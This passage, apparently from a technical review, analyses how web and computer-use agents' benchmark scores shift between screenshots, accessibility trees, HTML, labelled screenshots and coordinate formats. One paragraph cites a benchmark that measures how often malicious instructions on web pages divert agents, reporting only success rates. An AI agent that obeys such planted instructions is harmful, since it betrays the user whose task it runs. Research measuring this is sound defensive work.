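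To limit missing information, they kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly as text, got wrong without the replaced words, and answered correctly from captions of the pictures. They left that model out of the comparison. When they rebuilt the set with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the ranking of nine tested models stayed the same.

Further tests on nine models separated several possible causes. In one, the researchers kept the original text and added blank white images of the same size and number as the pictures. In another, they replaced the words with images of those words. The scores for four of the models, in percent, were:

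| Model | Text | Text plus blank images | Images of the words | Pictures of the things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7 | 71.4 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Blank images changed no model's score by more than a point, so length explains almost none of the loss. GPT-4.1 lost 1.9 points when it read the words from images and another 14.5 when it had to recognise pictures. LLaVA-OV-7B lost nearly 40 points when the words were shown as images.

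Some of the loss with pictures may still come from missing information. Two people chose the right meaning out of four for 92.0% and 89.2% of a sample of pictures, and the wrong options were usually easy to rule out. The average question has 4.6 pictures, so if people misidentify 8% to 11% of pictures independently, about a third or more of the questions contain at least one that a person would get wrong. Such a mistake might not change the answer, though, and the caption test had already removed questions whose pictures misled Gemini.

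### Dividing a 20-point drop

Suppose an agent trained on screenshots solves 60 of 100 web tasks with screenshots and 40 with accessibility trees. A researcher wants to know how much of this 20-point drop could come from the agent's reliance on screenshots. The numbers below are also invented.

First, a person attempts every task using only the trees and finds that ten are impossible because the necessary buttons have no names. To measure how much harder trees are to use on the other 90 tasks, the researcher trains a comparison agent from the agent's base model, giving it equal practice in both formats.

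| Tasks | Agent, screenshots | Agent, trees | Comparison agent, screenshots | Comparison agent, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 impossible from trees | 7 | 1 | not needed | not needed |
| 90 others | 53 | 39 | 52 | 47 |

On the ten impossible tasks, the agent drops from seven successes to one lucky guess, so missing information accounts for 6 points. On the other 90, it loses 14 points, but the comparison agent also loses 5. The researcher attributes those 5 points to the cost of extracting information from trees, which leaves 9:

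$$20 = \underbrace{6}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{5}_{\text{extraction cost}} + \underbrace{9}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The remainder is an upper bound on reliance because it includes any other cause that the controls missed. The person may have recognised some nameless buttons from experience with websites. If so, a few of the 90 tasks also lack information that the agent needs. Practice with trees may also have taught the comparison agent a skill that the original agent lacks, such as keeping track of deeply nested lists.

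The bound holds only if the researcher has not overestimated the other two parts. If the shared base model already worked better with screenshots, the comparison agent may still rely on them somewhat despite its balanced practice. Some of its 5-point loss would then come from that reliance, and the remainder would be too small.

The remainder is also uncertain because it is a difference between two differences. In the earlier worked example, comparing two interfaces task by task on 100 tasks gave a standard error of about 5 points. If both drops here have standard errors of that size and the errors are independent, the remainder has a standard error of about 7 points, so a remainder of 9 points could easily be chance. With four times as many tasks, its standard error would fall to about 3.5 points.

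## What happens when screenshots are swapped for accessibility trees or HTML?

The effect of the swap depends heavily on the model. In a 2026 comparison on office tasks, replacing accessibility trees with HTML raised one model's success rate by 17.5 points and lowered another's by 18.8. Some models that handle text reasonably well can do almost nothing from a screenshot, but at least one did nearly three times as well from screenshots as from accessibility trees.

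### Early comparisons

Later studies generally chose from the observation formats used in three benchmarks from 2023 and 2024. WebArena has agents work on copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images, and OSWorld uses real desktop applications. The formats are a screenshot, an accessibility tree, both together, or a screenshot with set-of-mark labels, which are numbered boxes drawn over the elements so the model can refer to them by number.

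Raw HTML was often too long for early models to accept. Pages in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the ServiceNow business platform, take 40,000 to 500,000 tokens as HTML, according to *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026). Developers therefore filtered the HTML or used accessibility trees, and most continued to do so after models could read longer inputs.

Earlier models often did poorly with screenshots alone. *SCIENCEBOARD* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 169 tasks in scientific software, such as a molecule viewer and a planetarium program. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 2 tasks with screenshots alone, 13 with accessibility trees alone and 24 with both.

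### HTML against accessibility trees

Enomoto and colleagues tested 11 models, some at two reasoning levels, for a total of 15 settings on 330 WorkArena tasks. The agent could take up to 15 steps per task. It named its targets by identifiers that appear in both the accessibility tree and the HTML, so only the observation changed. GPT-5.1 used an average of about 6,700 input tokens per step with trees and 56,700 with HTML.

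These are the success rates for 11 of the settings, in percent. Four of the models could not take images.

| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree plus screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 55.8 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 49.1 | 57.9 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large reasoning budget | 45.5 | 56.7 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, small reasoning budget | 28.5 | 34.5 | 32.7 |
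| o3-mini, high reasoning | 39.7 | 32.1 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 46.7 | 38.8 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning | 33.6 | 24.8 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 46.4 | 27.6 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 20.0 | 18.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2 | 3.6 | – |

With 330 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the larger differences are not due to chance. But the tasks are ten variants each of only 33 types, so it is less clear how well the results would apply to other kinds of work.

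The best format varies by model. Enomoto and colleagues conclude that HTML suits more capable models and accessibility trees suit less capable ones. They use closed models as a proxy for high capability and open-weight models as a proxy for low capability. They attribute o3-mini's worse results to a limited ability to handle long inputs.

General capability can't fully explain why HTML helps some models and hurts others. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a large reasoning budget and both gpt-oss models with high reasoning all solved 45% to 47% of tasks from accessibility trees. With HTML, Gemini gained 11 points, the larger gpt-oss model lost 8 and the smaller one lost 19. The difference could come from skill with long inputs or from how much HTML each model saw in training.

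### Why the same HTML helps and harms

Switching from the accessibility tree to HTML makes the input about eight times longer and, in this study, adds layout information from the page's style rules, which the tree leaves out. A gain may therefore come from the extra information, but a loss is harder to blame on missing information because the HTML should contain nearly everything in the tree.

The results by task type help separate the two effects. This table shows how many more or fewer tasks each model solved with HTML than with accessibility trees, calculated from the published percentages. GPT-5.1 and the last three models used high reasoning.

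| Type of task (number) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | o3-mini | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter a list (60) | +39 | +29 | +3 | +6 | +3 |
| Sort a list (60) | 0 | +22 | +8 | −8 | −7 |
| Read a chart (40) | +5 | +10 | +4 | +9 | +1 |
| Fill in a form (50) | +4 | −6 | −18 | −13 | −18 |
| Search a knowledge base (10) | 0 | +1 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Order from a catalogue (90) | 0 | +2 | −18 | −20 | −37 |
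| Use menus (20) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five models did at least slightly better with HTML on filters and charts, even those that did worse with HTML overall. This suggests that accessibility trees omit or obscure something these tasks need. On catalogue orders, Claude and GPT-5.1 did about as well with either format, while gpt-oss-20b lost 37 of 90 tasks with HTML. That loss comes from the model, since the HTML must have contained enough information for other models to place the orders.

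gpt-oss-20b may do worse with HTML because it handles long inputs poorly or because it saw little HTML during agent training, so the drop doesn't show that it relies on accessibility trees. Padding the trees to the length of the HTML would show whether length alone causes the drop.

Enomoto and colleagues examined the actions that the browser rejected to find the cause. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b named far more elements that didn't exist on the page. Gemini 2.5 Flash did too with its small reasoning budget, but not with its large one, and GPT-5.1's count barely changed. This fits the idea that some models lose track of identifiers in long inputs.

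Clicks that failed because a different element covered the target also became rarer in every model the researchers examined. The HTML included each element's z-index, a number that determines which of two overlapping elements lies on top. The researchers suspect that models, especially the stronger ones, used it to avoid covered buttons. They did not test this by removing the z-index values, so other parts of the HTML may explain the improvement.

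### Does more reasoning favour HTML?

For two models, the gain from using HTML instead of accessibility trees grew with more reasoning. GPT-5.1 gained 8.8 points at low reasoning and 17.5 at high reasoning, and Gemini gained 6.0 with the small reasoning budget and 11.2 with the large one. As a proportion of its score with trees, Gemini's gain rose only from 21% to 25%.

The gpt-oss models do not fit this pattern. Extra reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 26 points with accessibility trees and by 9 with HTML, so its loss from using HTML instead of trees grew from 1.8 points to 18.8. For gpt-oss-120b, the loss stayed at about 8 points. More reasoning seems to increase the benefit of HTML for models that can already use it, a narrower claim than the one in the paper's summary.

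Adding past observations had a much more uniform effect. When Enomoto and colleagues kept the tree format but also showed the agent its observations from the previous four steps, scores rose in all nine settings, by 0.3 to 10.9 points. The agents also tended to repeat their last action less often, which suggests the older observations helped them keep track of what they had already done.

### Tags or indentation?

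The main comparison had a confound. The accessibility trees used indentation to show how elements were nested, whereas the HTML used tags. A model might do better with HTML just because it had seen a lot of tagged text, so Enomoto and colleagues also tested trees written with tags and HTML written with indentation.

| Model | Tree, indented | Tree, tagged | HTML, indented | HTML, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
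| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large budget | 45.5 | – | 48.2 | 56.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 46.7 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 38.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 46.4 | 48.2 | 14.8 | 27.6 |

The direction of the effect stayed the same. Gemini still did slightly better with HTML when both formats used indentation, and the gpt-oss models still did worse with HTML whether both formats used indentation or tags. GPT-5.1's advantage with HTML fell from 17.5 points to 13.3 when the accessibility tree also had tags.

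The researchers take this as evidence that content matters and markup style does not explain the result, but style made a considerable difference. Indenting the same HTML lowered Gemini's score by 8.5 points and the gpt-oss models' scores by 12 to 13. When both formats were indented, Gemini's advantage with HTML shrank from 11.2 points to 2.7, which is within the noise.

This conversion lowered the score of every model tested. If it dropped only the tags and kept every attribute, it is the closest the study comes to a swap that preserves information. A loss shared by every model would normally suggest that the format itself is worse, but it could also come from a shared reliance on ordinary HTML, because nearly all language models have read enormous amounts of it in pretraining and very little HTML without tags.

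### Text against images

Sun, Liu and colleagues ran five models with all four established formats. The table shows how many of the 169 tasks four of the models solved, calculated from the success rates in each scientific field. The fifth model, InternVL3-78B, solved no more than 5 tasks in any format.

| Model | Screenshot | Tree | Both | Set-of-mark labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 13 | 24 | 6 |
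| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18 | 22 | 26 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 | 8 | 21 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 8 | 20 | 8 |

Qwen2.5-VL did better with screenshots, solving 22 tasks from them and 8 from accessibility trees, while GPT-4o solved only 2 from screenshots and 13 from trees. The two differences add up to 25 tasks, about four times the standard error if the runs are independent, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Sun, Liu and colleagues attribute Qwen's result to its skill with graphical interfaces.

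One format being simply poor cannot explain why GPT-4o did better with accessibility trees and Qwen did better with screenshots. If the trees lacked essential information, GPT-4o should not have done better with them, and if the screenshots were illegible, Qwen should have failed with them too. It is still possible that each format omits something different and that the models solved different tasks.

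The other three models in the table did best with both the tree and the screenshot. Adding the tree to the screenshot also helped some newer models that the study did not test on trees alone. GPT-5 went from 15 solved tasks to 42, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 13 to 29. Qwen2.5-VL did no better when it also received the tree.

GPT-4o did poorly with screenshots at least partly because it had trouble finding the right place to click. In four of the six fields, Sun, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o plan from screenshots while another model located the elements. The average success rate was 17.0% when Qwen2.5-VL located them, compared with 0.8% when GPT-4o did both jobs. Switching from accessibility trees to screenshots often changes the required action as well as the observation, so the drop in performance may have little to do with how well a model understands the image.

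### When the website's design changes too

An agent's observations also change when someone redesigns the website. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) presents an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs each, most of which imitate different periods of the web. The oldest may put the search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern one has icon-based controls and pop-up advertisements. The content and the 231 goals stay the same. People solved 97.1% of the test tasks under every design, so the redesigns did not make the tasks impossible.

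The researchers showed three vision models the sites in four formats. The table gives the average success rate in percent, with the range across the six designs in brackets, in percentage points. Two of the averages for set-of-mark labels were calculated from the scores for each design.

| Model | HTML | Tree | Screenshot | Set-of-mark labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | 24.3 (7.4) | 23.0 (8.1) | 0.6 (1.0) | 11.9 (18.8) |
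| Qwen-3 VL 8B Thinking | 12.6 (4.8) | 12.8 (7.1) | 0.8 (1.3) | 4.8 (11.0) |
| Gemma-3 12B | 15.3 (7.2) | 18.3 (6.5) | 8.8 (2.6) | 11.0 (7.4) |

Every model here does best with text, next best with labelled screenshots and worst with plain screenshots. HTML and accessibility trees score within 3 points of each other, a much smaller gap than on WorkArena. This may be partly because these sites are lightweight reconstructions, which probably produce far shorter HTML than ServiceNow does.

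Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents are more vulnerable to redesigns when they work from images. The results with labelled screenshots support this for the two Qwen models, but not for Gemma. With these screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B solved 2.6% of tasks under the oldest design and 21.4% under the fourth, while its scores with text varied by about 8 points. Gemma's scores varied by 7.4 points with labelled screenshots and by almost the same amount with text.

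Some of the smaller ranges may be noise. The researchers ran each design's 103 test goals three times. At success rates around 20%, random variation between runs could alone produce a range of up to about 6 percentage points across six designs. The plain-screenshot results are weak evidence either way, because a Qwen model that solves under 1% of tasks can hardly do worse.

### Training on one design or several

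Ishmam and Marino then trained three text models on recorded runs by a stronger agent, always with accessibility trees as the observation. Their method trains each model to reproduce the stronger agent's reasoning, plans and notes as well as its actions.

Qwen-3 4B, trained only on the oldest design, shows how training on one design can make a model rely on it. Its scores fell as the designs became more modern, from 23.0% on design 1 to 19.1%, 16.5%, 15.2% and 9.7% on designs 2 to 5. Without training, the same model scored 22.0% on the first design and 18.8% on the fifth, so training raised its score by one point on the first and lowered it by about nine on the fifth. Greater difficulty doesn't explain that loss, because the untrained model scored only 3.2 points lower on the fifth design than on the first.

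The next table shows success rates on the sixth design, which none of these training sets included.

| Model | No training | Trained on design 1 | Trained on design 5 | Trained on designs 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 23.0 | 12.9 | 17.8 | 29.7 |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | 29.5 | 13.3 | 15.9 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.8 | 11.7 | 16.5 | 26.2 |

All three models did much better on the new design after training on five designs than after training on one. The Thinking model's gain only offset earlier damage, leaving it slightly below its untrained version. Training on a single design had also lowered its score on that same design, from 29.1% to 14.6% in the case of the first design, so a failure to adapt can't fully explain its losses.

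The benefit may come from more training examples rather than more variety. The researchers collected 757 successful runs across six designs, about 126 per design. If they trained on all the runs, the model with five designs saw about five times as many examples as a model with one. They report that scores with their method rose roughly in line with the number of examples. A fair test of variety would train every model on the same number of runs and change only how many designs those runs came from.

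Training on more designs did not reliably help when the models learned to copy only actions. Qwen-3 4B averaged 19.5% after this kind of training on the sixth design and 18.5% after training on all six. With the fuller method and all six designs, it reached 37.7%. What a model learns to imitate seems to matter at least as much as how many designs it is trained on.

### A null result on a small sample

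Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found no significant effect from adding screenshots to accessibility trees. Their benchmark tests whether malicious instructions on a web page can divert an agent from its task. To choose an observation format, they ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on a copy of Google Calendar. The model completed 13 of 104 tasks (12.5%) with trees alone and 9 of 105 (8.6%) with both. The attacks succeeded in 8.7% of runs with trees alone and 10.5% with both.

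Neither difference is statistically significant. The paper reports p-values above 0.5 for both. For task completion, Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.38, which is also not significant.

The sample was too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. With about 105 runs per condition and a baseline score of 12.5%, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 28% or a fall to about 2.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 4. Enomoto and colleagues found that screenshots raised the same model's score on WorkArena by 3.0 or 4.2 points, depending on its reasoning budget. Detecting a 4-point rise from 12.5% would take about 1,200 runs per condition.

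The evidence may be even weaker than 105 runs would suggest. The benchmark has three calendar tasks and 35 templates for malicious instructions, which make 105 combinations. If each run used one of these combinations, the comparison covers only three different tasks.

Adding a screenshot is also a smaller change than replacing the tree with one. The agent keeps everything it had before and can ignore the screenshot, so an agent that relied entirely on trees could perform the same after the addition and still fail when given only screenshots.

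### Models trained mainly on screenshots

Developers have increasingly moved to agents that see only the screen. In *OS-Omni*, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models on desktop, phone and web tasks using only screenshots, because every platform can supply them. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, averaging 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. GPT-4o's weak results with screenshots are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do with them.

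These scores don't measure how well the same models would do with text. The OS-Omni software can also supply accessibility trees, alone or with screenshots, so researchers could test the swap on the same tasks wherever the trees are complete enough.

The closest evidence on such a swap is Qwen2.5-VL's drop from 22 completed tasks to 8 in ScienceBoard. This drop would be expected if the model had learned to operate software mainly from images, but also if it had strong vision and a weaker grasp of long structured text, whatever formats its agent training contained. UI-TARS, which was built specifically to operate graphical interfaces, would have been a more direct test, but Sun, Liu and colleagues ran it only on screenshots.

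*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) trained web agents on observations that always paired an accessibility tree with a labelled screenshot. An agent trained this way could come to depend on the tree, the screenshot or having both, and its score with the full pair would not show which. A researcher could test this by removing one part at a time and comparing the drops in score with those of a second copy of the model that had also trained on each part alone.

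## What changes when an agent must click by coordinates instead of element labels?

An agent that must click by coordinates has to locate the element on the screen as well as choose it from the available options. Early general-purpose models were far better at choosing a label than at giving coordinates. Many newer models click well by coordinates, but they use different coordinate scales, and a harness that assumes the wrong scale will click in the wrong place even when the model's answer is correct.

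### One click in three forms

Suppose the "Submit" button from earlier has its centre at pixel (640, 412) on a 1920 by 1080 screen. An agent could press it in three ways:

| How the agent names the button | What the model receives | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Element identifier | A text list with the line `- button "Submit" [ref=e12]` | `click(e12)` |
| Set-of-mark label | A screenshot with a box numbered 7 around the button | `click(7)` |
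| Coordinates | A plain screenshot | `click(640, 412)` |

When the model gives an identifier such as `e12`, the harness looks it up in its record of the page and clicks that element. Set-of-mark labels take more preparation. Before the model receives the screenshot, a program finds the elements the agent might use, draws a numbered box around each and stores the boxes' positions. When the model answers 7, the harness clicks inside box 7.

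When an agent clicks by coordinates, the harness reads the two numbers from the model's text, converts them to screen pixels if they are on another scale, and clicks whatever is at that point. It has no list of labeled elements in which to look up the target.

A click can fail in two ways. In a choice error, the agent chooses the wrong element, such as "Cancel" instead of "Submit". In an expression error, it chooses "Submit" but its output points somewhere else. The schema-form gap has a similar cause, in that the agent chooses the right action but writes it in the wrong form. Expression errors are harder to notice with coordinates because almost any pair of numbers is a valid place to click, so a near miss returns no error message. With element labels, the harness can reject an identifier that isn't on the page.

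### Early tests with GPT-4V

*Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the labels for general images such as photographs. A program divided each picture into numbered regions. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, then gave the number of the region that matched a phrase, such as "the laptop behind the beer bottle". On a sample of 100 photographs, it found the right object 86.4% of the time with labels and 25.7% when it had to write coordinates.

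Answering with coordinates required more of GPT-4V, because it had to write out a box that fitted the object. With labels, it only had to choose among regions that another program had already outlined. In a related test that scored the outline itself, replacing the automatic outlines with the dataset's own raised the score from 75.6 to 90.1. Yang and colleagues also tried a few examples on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, which could hardly interpret the labels.

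Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, tested labels on web pages. In their agent, SeeAct, GPT-4V first looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words, for example clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. A separate step, called grounding, turns the description into an element on the page. The researchers compared four ways of doing this:

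- The model states the element's text and type, and a program searches the page for a match.
- The model reads the number of a box drawn on the screenshot.
- The model picks from a list of elements written as HTML.
- A person reads the description and identifies the element.

For the boxes and the list, a ranking model first shortlisted 50 elements, and GPT-4V received them in groups of 17. The table gives the percentage of steps in which both the element and the operation were right, on 30 tasks from each of three test sets.

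| Grounding | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and type | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| Numbered boxes | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| List of elements | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Person | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

The last row shows how often GPT-4V described the right action. With numbered boxes, its score was 38 to 51 points lower. Only the grounding differed, so these losses are mostly expression errors. The 35% to 38% of steps that failed even with a person's help are harder to classify. Some were wrong choices, but the test accepted only the recorded action, so other valid actions also counted as failures.

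Zheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V's description was right but it chose the wrong box. In 46, GPT-4V found the right box but gave the wrong number. In the other 54, the element had no label in the image, and GPT-4V made one up when it should have answered "NA". Some of those elements may have had a label in another group of 17 elements. For the rest, the labeling process had removed an action that the task needed, so no model could have answered correctly.

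The study did not test GPT-4V with coordinates. Its only agent that worked with pixels was CogAgent, which got 13% to 18% of steps right. Because CogAgent is a different model, its score is weak evidence of how coordinates compare with labels.

### How precisely newer models click

Developers have since trained many models to output coordinates directly. ScreenSpot-V2 and ScreenSpot-Pro test this skill on its own by giving the model a screenshot and a short instruction and checking whether its click falls inside the target's box. According to *GUI-Libra* (2026), most ScreenSpot-V2 screenshots are smaller than 2560 by 1440 pixels, while those in ScreenSpot-Pro go up to 5120 by 2880 and have smaller, more crowded targets. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) draws its tasks mainly from professional software, such as engineering design and video production tools.

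Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, list published scores for three models that share the same base and differ only in later training:

| Model | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.8 | 27.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 89.7 | 42.0 |
| GTA1-7B | 92.4 | 50.1 |

All three can hit most targets on ordinary screens. Further training on graphical interfaces, which for GTA1 included rewards for clicks that hit the target, added less than 4 points on those screens but more than 22 on the professional ones. The best ScreenSpot-Pro score that Wang and colleagues cite is 80.5%.

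Some of the remaining misses come from fine detail. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) trains a model to focus on progressively smaller parts of the screen before it answers. UI-TARS-1.5-7B reached 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro this way, but it was also trained on 18,500 new examples, which may have helped it choose the right target as well as click more accurately.

The strongest recent models can complete long tasks by clicking on coordinates. GPT-6 Astra solved 201 of OS-Omni's 300 screenshot-only tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 200. Shen and colleagues still list clicking a neighbouring control among the most common errors.

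### When the numbers are on another scale

Models write coordinates in several conventions. Absolute coordinates are measured in pixels from the top left corner of the image. Normalised coordinates give the position relative to the image's width and height, on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1000.

The *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) describes a model trained with coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000. Its developers chose this scale because they say its fixed range makes positions easier to learn. *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) prompts its model for coordinates as fractions with three decimal places.

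For other models, the evidence comes from how benchmarks handle their coordinates. *MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of medical software, treats coordinates from Qwen3-VL and OS-Atlas as values on the scale from 0 to 1000, those from AGUVIS and UGround as fractions, and those from GPT-5 and Gemma-3 as pixels. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) prompts UI-TARS for pixel coordinates. These choices suggest, but don't prove, which convention each model was trained on.

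To convert from the scale of 0 to 1000 to pixels on a screen of width $W$ and height $H$, a harness calculates

$$x_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{x}{1000}\,W, \qquad y_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{y}{1000}\,H.$$

On the 1920 by 1080 screen, the "Submit" button at pixel (640, 412) is therefore at about (333, 381) on the other scale. Both answers are correct, but each misses if the harness reads it in the wrong convention:

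| Model's answer | Harness reads it as | Where the click lands | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (640, 412) | Pixels | (640, 412) | None |
| (333, 381) | 0 to 1000 | (639, 411) | About 1 pixel each way |
| (333, 381) | Pixels | (333, 381) | 307 pixels left, 31 up |
| (640, 412) | 0 to 1000 | (1229, 445) | 589 pixels right, 33 down |

Both wrong clicks are still on the screen, so nothing alerts the agent or the researcher to the mistake.

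A harness that guesses the convention can make the problem harder to spot. The harness in *OpenGCUA* (2026) uses the scale from 0 to 1000 but treats a pair as pixels if either number is above 1000. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, a model that always answered in pixels would click correctly on nearly all of the right half and wrongly on most of the left. With targets spread evenly, about half of its clicks would land in the wrong place, and a researcher could easily mistake this for poor aim. The harness also reads a pair as fractions if neither number is above 1, so `click(1, 1)` lands in the bottom right corner.

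Resizing the screenshot adds another coordinate scale. *GUIGuard-Bench* tells Claude to treat an Android screenshot as 705 by 1567 pixels. A 1080 by 2400 phone screen would be that size if shrunk to about 65%, so the harness would have to multiply Claude's coordinates by roughly 1.5 to find the real position on such a phone. An agent may also need two scales in one task. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) prompts its model to give the final answer on a scale from 0 to 1000, while its image-cropping tool takes pixels.

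Changing the convention would be a clean test of structural reliance because the agent sees the same image and takes the same number of steps. The swap is also reversible apart from rounding, which moves a click by at most about a pixel on this screen. A researcher could ask for the unfamiliar convention, state the screen's size in the prompt, and score every answer under both conventions. If the prompt asks for pixels and the model answers (333, 381), it has found the button but kept its old scale, just as AgentLM kept sending `click` after the action was renamed. A miss under both conventions would point to another problem, such as faulty arithmetic in the conversion.

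Benchmarks usually adapt the output format to each model, as *MedSPOT* and *GUIGuard-Bench* do. This makes comparisons of skill fairer but hides any dependence on the format. *ScreenHaystack* (2026), for example, asks most models for a point but lets UI-Venus return a box, its usual output. *PointerBench* (2026) uses absolute pixels and a 1024 by 768 image for every model, and notes that it doesn't measure how well models handle other resolutions or coordinate formats.

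OS-Omni's prompts specify coordinates in pixels on Android and as fractions on iOS, where pixels are also allowed. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 81.3% of the Android tasks and 41.7% of the iOS tasks, but the apps, controls and action syntax also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the coordinate format.

### The same targets at another size

Wang and colleagues took 390 steps from recorded web tasks and varied the page while keeping the target the same. They showed each page in its original form, at 70% zoom, with smaller text, and with new styles and reordered buttons. They also wrote two versions of each instruction, one naming the target ("Submit") and one describing its position (the button above "Email"). The table shows the percentage of clicks that hit the target.

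| Model | Named, original | Named, 70% zoom | By position, original | By position, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 84.9 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 83.6 | 45.0 | 40.1 |

Comparing the two wordings helps to separate errors in choosing an element from errors in clicking on it. On the original pages, both wordings ask for a click on the same target in the same image, so they require equally precise aim. UI-TARS hit 91% of the targets when the instruction named them, so it could click accurately on nearly all of them. Most of its 56-point loss with the other wording must therefore come from choosing the wrong element.

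The losses from zooming out are smaller and harder to explain. Wang and colleagues think the models had memorised where elements tend to appear, because some clicks landed where the target would have been at the original size. But a target at 70% zoom also has about half its original area, so some clicks that would have hit its edge now miss.

Restyling the pages had little effect on average accuracy but changed many individual results. Of 4,680 predictions, 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. Zooming out changed a similar number, but twice as many became wrong as became right.

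Wang and colleagues found both kinds of error when they read examples of failures. Some models named the right element in their reasoning but gave coordinates somewhere else. Others chose the wrong element, such as the words "First Name" when the task needed the text field below them. The researchers did not count how often each error happened.

### Fewer options and easier aim

A swap from labels to coordinates also changes how hard the click is. One way to see this is to compare the odds that a random answer would be right:

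| Way of naming the target | Odds of a random hit |
|---|---|
| One of 50 labels | 1 in 50 |
| Coordinates, 120 by 40 pixel button, 1920 by 1080 screen | 1 in 432 |
| Coordinates, 20 by 20 pixel icon, same screen | 1 in 5,184 |
| Coordinates, 20 by 20 pixel icon, 5120 by 2880 screen | 1 in 36,864 |

Labels narrow the choice to a list and spare the agent from working out where to click. An agent that had never seen a label in training could therefore still do better with them, and a drop in its performance on returning to coordinates would not be evidence of reliance. In *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of business software from Salesforce, Claude Sonnet 4 stated that it would select "Case" but gave coordinates that landed on nearby text. It picked the right element in a harness that let it choose elements by number.

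Labels can also make a task harder. The list may leave out the target. *SCUBA* reports that the same harness's standard page parser failed to detect an "Add" button, which made the task impossible. Yang and colleagues warn that numeric labels can confuse a model when the picture is already full of numbers, and they had to move aside some labels that covered small regions. In *GPTNT* (2026), where pairs of agents play a bomb-disposal game, a Qwen model mistook the colours of the labels for the colours of the buttons underneath.

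Even the style of the labels can matter. When Yang and colleagues added boxes to labels with numbers and shaded regions, GPT-4V's score at matching phrases to objects rose from 84.4% to 89.2%. The sample was small, so part of that gain may be due to chance.

These effects may explain why labels help some models and hurt others. In the ScienceBoard tests by Sun and colleagues, adding labels to the screenshots helped GPT-4o slightly but hurt Qwen2.5-VL badly. Labels reduce the number of options and make aiming easier, which should have helped Qwen too. Qwen could have done worse because of clutter, missing labels or a habit of answering in coordinates, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

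A researcher could separate these causes by moving from labels to coordinates in stages:

| What the model receives | What it must output | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled screenshot and a list of each label's coordinates | Label number | – |
| The same | Coordinates | Only the form of the answer |
| Labelled screenshot without the list | Coordinates | The agent must locate the target itself |
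| Plain screenshot | Coordinates | The boxes and their clutter disappear |

In the second row, the agent can copy the coordinates from the list, so it has the same options as before and does not have to estimate where an element is on the screen. A drop in performance there would be the best evidence that the agent relies on labels. A drop in the third row would mostly reflect the difficulty of estimating positions, and a gain in the last row would suggest that the labels had been hurting performance.

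## How much do coding agents' scores change when the harness is swapped?

Most of the tests so far changed one part of an interface. Coding agents allow a much larger change, because the same model can run inside many complete harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or the open-source OpenCode. When researchers swap one mature harness for another and keep the model and tasks fixed, a recent model's score usually moves by a few points. Some pairings of model and harness score at least 8 points lower, and scores can drop far more with a bare or badly connected harness.

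### The case for a large effect

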